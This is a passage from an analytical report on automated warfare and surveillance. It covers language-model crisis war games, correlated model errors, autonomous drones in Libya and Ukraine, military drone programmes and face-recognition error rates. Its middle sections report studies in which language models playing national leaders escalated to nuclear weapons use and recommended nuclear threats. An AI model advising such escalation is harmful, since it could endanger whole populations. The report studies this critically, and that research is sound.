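### Human players with automated forces

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has used war games to study automated forces under human command. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, written after one such game, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended evaluating how new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict. They also called for games with more scenarios.

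A second RAND team, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), worked at the scale of a single company of soldiers. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, they changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Such a game can show how commanders might use these vehicles, but it cannot reveal a software flaw that nobody wrote into the rules.

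Games with human players also rarely produce reliable rates. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that such games are expensive to repeat and that players differ in background and mood. Players also tend to act more readily than real leaders would.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the software behind chatbots, made war games easier to repeat because they can play every side. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five of them in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

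Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Payne's own experiment used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

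In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. The table shows how often each model used them, along with its wins against other models.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
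| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. When one player made a nuclear threat or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the experiment. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The same accident would have done much less harm earlier in a crisis. Three extra steps turn a first mention of nuclear weapons into a direct nuclear threat, but a series of tactical strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital.

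### Whether the rules or the models caused the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The models did not see the numerical value of each action, but they saw the territorial balance and the opponent's recent moves, so they could infer which actions gained territory.

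The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told of the taboo on nuclear weapons, but also that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of the regime.

Still, the rules cannot explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against a copy of itself, neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. This was the only game without nuclear use. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the only reason for this difference, since the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

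League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, got a different result. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again after the researchers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

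This suggests that the goal matters more than any built-in tendency to escalate, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They do not know whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because of the free choice of moves. Even if the goals are the reason, that is only partly reassuring, because armed forces normally give their systems goals.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, which tested single decisions instead of whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected some 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of these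 answers.

The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. An average game in Payne's experiment had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The scoring, the prompts and the back-and-forth between players could help explain the rest of the difference.

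Small changes to a question can also affect a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but not significantly for the other five models. The country the models were advising made a bigger difference. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

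*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion. Escalation included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result provides little evidence about the use of force.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Nine models received the same history of a nine-round crisis and chose the next move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English. But the rules again favoured a strike, because only one side had nuclear weapons and using them won the game with no risk of retaliation.

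The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five would pass a single test 80 per cent of the time. However, this randomness also makes it less likely that every copy of a model will give the same bad advice at once.

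Together, the experiments give strong evidence that goals, rules and wording can change how far language models escalate. The evidence that the models are more aggressive than people is weaker, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and neither Payne nor League and Dawson had people play the same game.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the person who has to approve it notices the mistake. People may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. They can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct output, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count the Vincennes shootdown as an example of aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

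Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias and algorithm aversion in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the algorithm's advice would suggest automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite the algorithm's good advice would suggest aversion.

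In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which suggests that military education may reduce this bias.

Factors other than training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested in AI. The public also answered about two years earlier, when most people had less experience with AI tools. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

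The task was also easier in two respects than approving targets in war. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they had something to compare it with, whereas an officer working through a list of proposed targets usually sees the software's answer first. The survey also took about 12 minutes, while an officer may have to stay alert for hours.

More accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, if a program is wrong about 5 per cent of its targets and officers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, 1 per cent of all proposals are mistakes that get through. If a better program is wrong only 1 per cent of the time but officers catch just 10 per cent of its mistakes,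 0.9 per cent still get through, so the number of wrongful attacks hardly changes even though the program makes a fifth as many errors.

Neither survey tested serving officers approving a stream of targets during a battle, so the surveys can't show how many mistakes officers would catch under time pressure. The Patriot crew that had about a minute to decide in 2003 is more realistic evidence, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often crews catch mistakes. It would be unwise to assume that human approval catches most errors when time is short.

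### How often different models make the same mistake

Dividing a fleet between two recognition models limits the damage only if the models make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models that answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

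Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models answered incorrectly. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of these questions may be misleading or have a mistake in the answer key, so not all of this agreement is necessarily a shared error.

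Letting several models vote does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was often outvoted. Shared errors are probably only part of the explanation, since including weaker models can also make a vote less accurate.

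Varied software can still help. Suppose a drone may fire only if two models give an object the same label, and both mislabel the same 1,000 objects. If they agree on a wrong label 33 per cent of the time, the check stops about 670 wrongful attacks. If they agree 60 per cent of the time, it still stops 400. The percentages come from quiz questions, and models that recognise vehicles might agree more or less often.

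How similarly models behave also depends on the task. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers. When the models were asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, because nearly every answer was no. A military would therefore need to compare models on the images and decisions it plans to use them for.

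Kim and colleagues also simulated how language models' shared judgements affect people. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error. But the simulation suggests that if one system wrongly rejects someone, or wrongly flags them as a suspect, another may make the same mistake.

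### When conditions change

Developers often test a recognition model on data that is too similar to its training data. Colijn and Podar describe the usual method, in which developers randomly divide one set of examples into two parts, train the model on the first and test it on the second. If all the pictures show tanks in summer, the test cannot measure how well the model recognizes tanks in snow.

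Adding a few pictures of snow to a test may not reveal how poorly a model performs in winter. Suppose a model is right about 98 per cent of summer pictures and 70 per cent of winter pictures, and only 2 per cent of the test pictures show winter. Its overall score would be about 97.4 per cent, but in a winter war it would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real loss of accuracy would differ between models and between changes such as snow, smoke or new camouflage. Developers can measure it by testing the model on pictures from a place or season left out of the training data.

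Language models can have a similar problem with unfamiliar situations. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation. A military that tested such a model only on famous crises could easily overestimate how well it would handle a new one.

### From experiments to real weapons

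The crisis simulations are more relevant to decision-support systems, which may summarise intelligence or suggest options to commanders, than to most of the weapons discussed so far. Weapons such as Patriot and the Harpy have no obvious need for a language model and do not decide whether to threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a leader in control could still receive bad advice from software.

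Even for decision support, the simulations leave out things a real adviser could do, such as ask for more information, consult allies or propose a private message to the other side. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of their escalation questions with the option "None of the above", and the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. A government would probably also give a model its own documents and instructions, which could make it more or less cautious. Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon, and these may behave differently.

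The simulations also do not reproduce the speed that makes a flash war plausible. Payne's players took turns, and each had to assess the situation and predict the opponent's next move before acting, whereas an automated air defence may have only seconds to respond. To test whether two such defences would escalate, researchers would need to connect realistic copies of both sides' secret software.

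## Autonomous weapons in use and the growth of fleets

Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Governments describe these defences openly and investigators have examined their accidents, so this use is confirmed. The evidence about newer weapons is weaker. Officials, soldiers or journalists have reported some of their abilities without outside confirmation, and others appear only in manufacturers' advertising.

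Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that armed forces at the time mostly used autonomous weapons against certain kinds of military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. A ship's close-in gun fits this description well.

The Harpy fits it less well, because it searches a wide area with nobody supervising each attack. According to an article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's case study, it can circle for up to nine hours, much longer than the two and a half hours in Scharre's comparison. Its autonomy is well established, and its manufacturer advertises it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that by 2024, 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munition. The specifications of at least 14 suggested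 that they could pursue individual people, but governments and manufacturers were often vague about whether anyone had used such modes in combat.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In 2021, two sentences in a 548-page report on violations of the Libyan arms embargo made it the best-known candidate for the first weapon to attack people autonomously.

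The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that the Tripoli government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

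The passage describes what the weapons could do without a data link, but identifies no attack in which a Kargu-2 or any other weapon selected and attacked a person by itself. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target. Howitzers and rocket launchers also supported the offensive, so it would be hard to trace any particular death to a drone. The Verge took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but the panel used that phrase for their Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel relied partly on confidential military sources, which outsiders cannot check.

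The Turkish denials don't settle the matter either. The chief executive of STM, which makes the drone, said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. But STM had advertised the drone's machine-learning software as effective against targets including people. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* reports that İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, also rejected the claim. But he was describing how the Turkish armed forces give orders, and Libyan forces may have used the weapon differently.

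The Kargu-2 was reportedly used in Libya, but an autonomous attack on a person there has not been confirmed. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Only the drone's settings, its flight log or a reliable witness from the unit that launched it could show which mode it was in.

### How a drone completes an attack without its radio link

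Far more evidence of automation in combat comes from Ukraine, but most of it concerns drones that finish an attack after a person has chosen the target. The most common are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from their cameras. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone just before it arrives. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes machine vision as Ukraine's answer to this problem.

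The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen. Software may mark possible vehicles or soldiers, but the pilot picks one and tells the drone to lock on. The drone then looks for the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in view. If the radio link fails, the drone continues until it hits. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the software guides the drone for the final several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

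During those seconds, nobody can stop the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The software could also lose track of a truck in smoke and follow a similar one. But a person selected the original target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in 2025 that such drones could not yet distinguish targets on their own. Russia first used machine vision in mid to late 2023, in the Lancet-3 loitering munition.

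Interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, automate more of the process. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes a demonstration in which the software detected a decoy before the pilot could see it and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until he could recognise the decoy's shape, ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls. He then pressed a button to attack.

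Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that one company had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure does not show how autonomous the weapon is, because approving the attack could be part of the remaining 5 per cent. A drone that attacks only other drones is inherently much less dangerous to civilians than one that hunts people, though wreckage can still fall on them.

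The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, examined Ukraine's use of AI in detail. Its *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that AI systems "typically" do not find, select and attack targets independently. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises this more strongly, saying CSIS concluded that full autonomy does not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. CSIS's wording leaves room for exceptions, and Russia's V2U may be one if reports about it are accurate.

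People can remotely control weapons even when no soldiers are on the battlefield, so these weapons are not necessarily autonomous. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder notes that people remotely controlled the ground robots in a similar operation near Kharkiv in December 2024.

### How well the guidance works and how common it is

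This kind of automatic steering, called terminal guidance, raised the share of FPV drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS. Units often needed only one or two drones where they had previously needed eight or nine. CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have an interest in good results. The comparison was also not a controlled trial, so units may have used the guided drones on easier targets or given them to better pilots.

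Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how often a drone reaches the object its pilot selected, not how often the pilot selected the right object. If pilots misidentify 5 per cent of their targets, a rise in the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent means that every 1,000 drones hit about 38 wrong objects instead of about 8. Correct hits rise in the same proportion, so the army could fly fewer drones for the same military effect.

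A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was still "raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground. CSIS, by contrast, describes a widely used system called VGI-9 that can track targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The accounts may differ because the technology improved after the soldier tried it, or because it works better on smooth roads than in fields.

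In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI functions, equal to 0.5 per cent of total production of about 2 million. This figure excludes modules that units added to ordinary drones. One Ukrainian company sells such a module for $50 to $100. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones received AI guidance on a large scale from 2025. Longer-range drones received it in spring 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front. The trend is plausible, but there is no good figure for the share of drones that have AI guidance today.

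Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to AI for overcoming jamming. The drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, which an enemy cannot jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard had cables by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Ukraine's central purchasing agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

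The spread of cable-controlled drones shows that jamming does not always push armies towards autonomy. A cable also lets the pilot turn the drone away from a civilian at the last moment, which terminal guidance without a link does not allow. But the cable limits how far the drone can fly, so AI guidance probably has a stronger advantage at long range.

### Production in Ukraine and Russia

Estimates of Ukraine's total drone production differ by about a million a year. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* gives about 5 million for 2025 and at least 8 million planned for 2026, while Robotics Press gives more than 4 million and more than 7 million for those years. Neither is a strong source. Exact figures are hard to obtain because volunteers pay for many drones and some brigades build their own, according to *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a study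 by KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research institute. The study estimates the value of Ukrainian production in 2025 at $6.3 billion.

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Fedorov's estimate that drones carry out about 95 per cent of Ukraine's battlefield strikes. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports his count of 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, each confirmed by video. Both figures include drones that a pilot steered all the way to the target, so they measure the growth of drone warfare in general rather than of autonomous weapons.

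The latest figure for Russian spending comes from Russia's enemy, Ukraine. Zelenskyy said in September 2026 that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show how many of the weapons could choose their own targets.

### American and Chinese plans

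In 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put its target at thousands or tens of thousands within 18 to 24 months. Much less public evidence is available on how many were delivered. The failed Navy tests of 2025 suggest that getting the machines to work together reliably is harder than delivering them.

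The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from $226 million the year before, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). If Congress approves the request, the group's budget will be more than 240 times as large.

The budget is a poor guide to the size of the future fleet because drone prices vary so widely. The Valkyrie, a large armed drone, costs $2 million to $5 million by its manufacturer's estimate. The whole budget would buy about 11,000 to 27,000 Valkyries, or almost 55 million small drones at $1,000 each. But the Pentagon would also have to pay for other things, such as testing, software and maintenance.

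On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to expand the military's use of drones and robots. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command is not yet fully established, and a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial operations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

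The command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A common-cause failure could become more likely if the headquarters gives many types of drone the same software. Such a failure could also become easier to stop, because one office might know which drones had received a faulty update and be able to ground them all. The memo's milestones, as Vincent describes them, concern staffing, legal powers and appointments, so they don't show which effect will be stronger.

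There is no comparable public figure for China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia aim to begin major automation of their armed forces in 2028–2030. They also describe Chinese plans to make the Wing Loong, a large armed drone, less dependent on a remote operator. These are plans, so they cannot be used to estimate how many Chinese weapons can attack autonomously now.

### Shared software, chips and suppliers

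Ukraine has at least 150 drone manufacturers, but a single flaw could affect drones from many of them because many of their drones can carry the same guidance equipment. For example, a Ukrainian recognition system called ZIR comes in a box about the size of a bar of soap and fits different types of drone. If 100 manufacturers each installed the same module in 10,000 drones, one faulty update could reach a million drones.

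The effect of a flaw would depend on what the module does. A flaw in terminal guidance would probably make drones miss or follow the wrong nearby object. A flaw in target recognition could mark tractors as military vehicles on thousands of screens, and the damage would depend on how carefully pilots checked. If a later version attacked without a pilot's approval, the same flaw could cause wrongful attacks across the whole front.

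Developers trained ZIR on publicly available data, according to CSIS. Another company that used the same pictures could build a separate model with some of the same weaknesses. An enemy could also study the pictures to find gaps in what the model has learned.

KSE Institute found that Ukraine still relies on Asian suppliers for microelectronics, motors and sensors. Ukrainian forces also widely use reconnaissance drones from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel, which the institute considers a security risk. A supplier that stopped deliveries could weaken many units at once without causing any wrongful attacks. A supplier that tampered with a chip or its software could do more harm, but the study reports no such case.

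Opposing sides in a war can also use products from the same supplier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Russia's Lancet uses an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small Western-made computer, to track targets. Two weapons with this computer could share a hardware fault or a security hole, but they would not necessarily misidentify the same objects, because that depends mainly on the recognition model each manufacturer installs.

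Shared data can create a similar dependence. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones to listen for drones across about 20,000 square kilometres. Within 12 seconds, it sends detections to Delta, a central platform that gives Ukrainian forces a common picture of the battlefield. CSIS gives Zvook's false-alarm rate as 1.6 per cent. If that is the share of detections that are false, the network is quite accurate, but each false alarm could still reach many units through Delta.

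None of this is enough to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, for any of these fleets. That would require a list of which drones use which models, chips and software versions, and records of how the drones failed. Armed forces have good reason to keep such a list secret, since an enemy could use it to choose the most valuable weakness to attack.

### Whether the weapons are already spreading

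Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) in November, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International said there were growing reports that armed forces were testing, integrating and deploying them. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV the same month describes more limited use, citing activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in "some select instances" but have not been widely rolled out.

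The two statements are compatible, since an army can deploy a weapon without using it widely. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which weapons count as autonomous. Autonomous drones have been common in Ukraine since 2025 if terminal guidance is enough to qualify. If the machine must also select the target, the public evidence supports only isolated and mostly unconfirmed cases outside air defence and radar-hunting munitions. The Associated Press account seems closer to the evidence under this stricter definition, which the campaigners' own statement uses.

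The stricter definition could soon matter less, because a drone that already recognises vehicles and steers itself into them may need only a software change to attack the first one it recognises. An army could therefore convert a large fleet much faster than it could build one, and outsiders might not notice the change.

### What battlefield observation misses

Video of a strike shows what the drone hit, but usually not whether a person or the software chose the target. Published videos are also a biased sample, because armed forces publish successful attacks more readily than mistakes. When a drone crashes, outsiders often can't tell whether jamming or a software fault caused it, and an explosion may destroy the evidence.

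Even a complete collection of strike videos would not give an error rate for target recognition, because it would leave out the suggestions that pilots rejected. If a program marked ten tractors as tanks and the pilots rejected all ten, none of those errors would appear in the videos.

A flaw that appears only in a crowded city or a desert could go unnoticed through millions of drone flights over eastern Ukraine. Researchers also can't use this war to learn whether autonomous weapons would turn a small incident into a war, because Ukraine and Russia were already fighting when these drones came into use. For that, researchers would need records of peacetime encounters between armed autonomous systems, including those that ended without a shot.

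## Automated surveillance and target lists: errors across whole populations

An automated surveillance system that rarely makes mistakes can still harm many people, because it checks everyone, and nearly everyone it checks is innocent. The harm from each false alarm depends on what police or soldiers do next.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a government is searching for 1,000 wanted people. Its cameras recognise 99 per cent of them and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The cameras raise 990 correct alarms however large the population is, but the number of false alarms grows with it.

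| People scanned | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10 million | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 100 million | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = *d* × *w* / (*d* × *w* + *f* × (*N* − *w*))

*N* is the number of people scanned, *w* the number of wanted people among them, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. A seller could truthfully call the system 99.9 per cent accurate in all three rows, because it correctly leaves almost everyone unflagged.

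Even if the cameras recognised every wanted person among 10 million people, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.01 per cent instead, about half the alarms would be correct.

The table counts one scan per person, but a commuter may pass several cameras a day. If errors were random, an innocent person scanned 1,000 times in a year would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, someone who looks like a wanted person will probably set off the cameras repeatedly, while most people never do. Clearing that person at one station does not prevent the next alarm unless the system records the correction.

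### Face recognition in Britain

London's police publish some of the error figures needed to test this arithmetic. Their live facial recognition system compares passers-by with a watchlist, and officers near the camera decide whether to stop anyone it flags. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and wrongly flagged 10 people. POST, which prepares research briefings for the UK Parliament, counts 2,077 alerts, so about 99.5 per cent were correct.

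The false-positive rate of about 0.0003 per cent is some 300 times lower than in the example above. At that rate, a search for 1,000 wanted people among 100 million would produce about 330 false alarms alongside the 990 correct matches.

A low false-alert rate does not guarantee that alerts are reliable. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That rate is slightly lower than the one London's police achieved, but the cameras detected nobody on the watchlist, so there were no correct alerts.

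The Metropolitan Police's false alerts did limited harm. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But after the system misidentified Shaun Thompson in February 2024, South East Londoner reports, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents.

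Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was 40 per cent, an unbiased system would produce eight or more black people among 10 false matches about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent of the time if the share was 60 per cent. The police send the cameras to areas with more crime, which affects who gets scanned and could create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

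British police also use a single national face recognition program to identify suspects after a crime. All 43 forces in England and Wales, along with several other agencies, can compare a picture of a suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. If one comparison in a million gave a false match, each search would return about 19 wrong photographs. The police therefore treat the results as leads, which an operator and an investigator are supposed to check.

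The test found that the program returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person's photograph was in the database. It also found that wrong matches were more likely for some demographic groups in certain circumstances. In tests of one British police system, Black women had the highest false-positive rate, at 9.9 per cent on one setting, according to POST.

After learning of the bias in 2024, police leaders raised the similarity score needed for a match, which reduced both false and correct matches. They lowered it again the same month in response to feedback from officers, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* says forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects. Because this one setting affected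 the bias in every force's searches, a single decision to lower it brought the bias back in all of them.

POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. But Biometric Update reports that a police inspection that year could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Inspectors also found that investigators had not always looked for other evidence before acting on a match. The Home Office has chosen a replacement program that showed no significant differences between groups in testing.

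### How a match leads to a detention or a strike

A camera network can become part of a kill chain, depending on who acts on its matches. A match might lead a police officer to question someone, a checkpoint guard to detain them, or a military headquarters to add them to a strike list.

The table shows 9,999 false alarms among 10 million people. If police cleared each innocent person in five minutes, those people would lose about 35 days in total. If police detained each of them for a year, they would lose almost 10,000 years. If an army attacked them, it could kill thousands of them, as well as people nearby.

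A wrong entry in a shared database can spread much like a false radar track, because a checkpoint, a patrol and a drone unit may all consult the same list. An intruder could cause such an error by adding a false name to the list, without having to hijack the cameras as Mirai's operators did.

Officials may also start searching a database for purposes its creators did not intend. POST notes that British police forces have run face-recognition searches on the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. These searches can falsely match people whom police have never arrested.

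### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. It gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports, and lists people for police to investigate.

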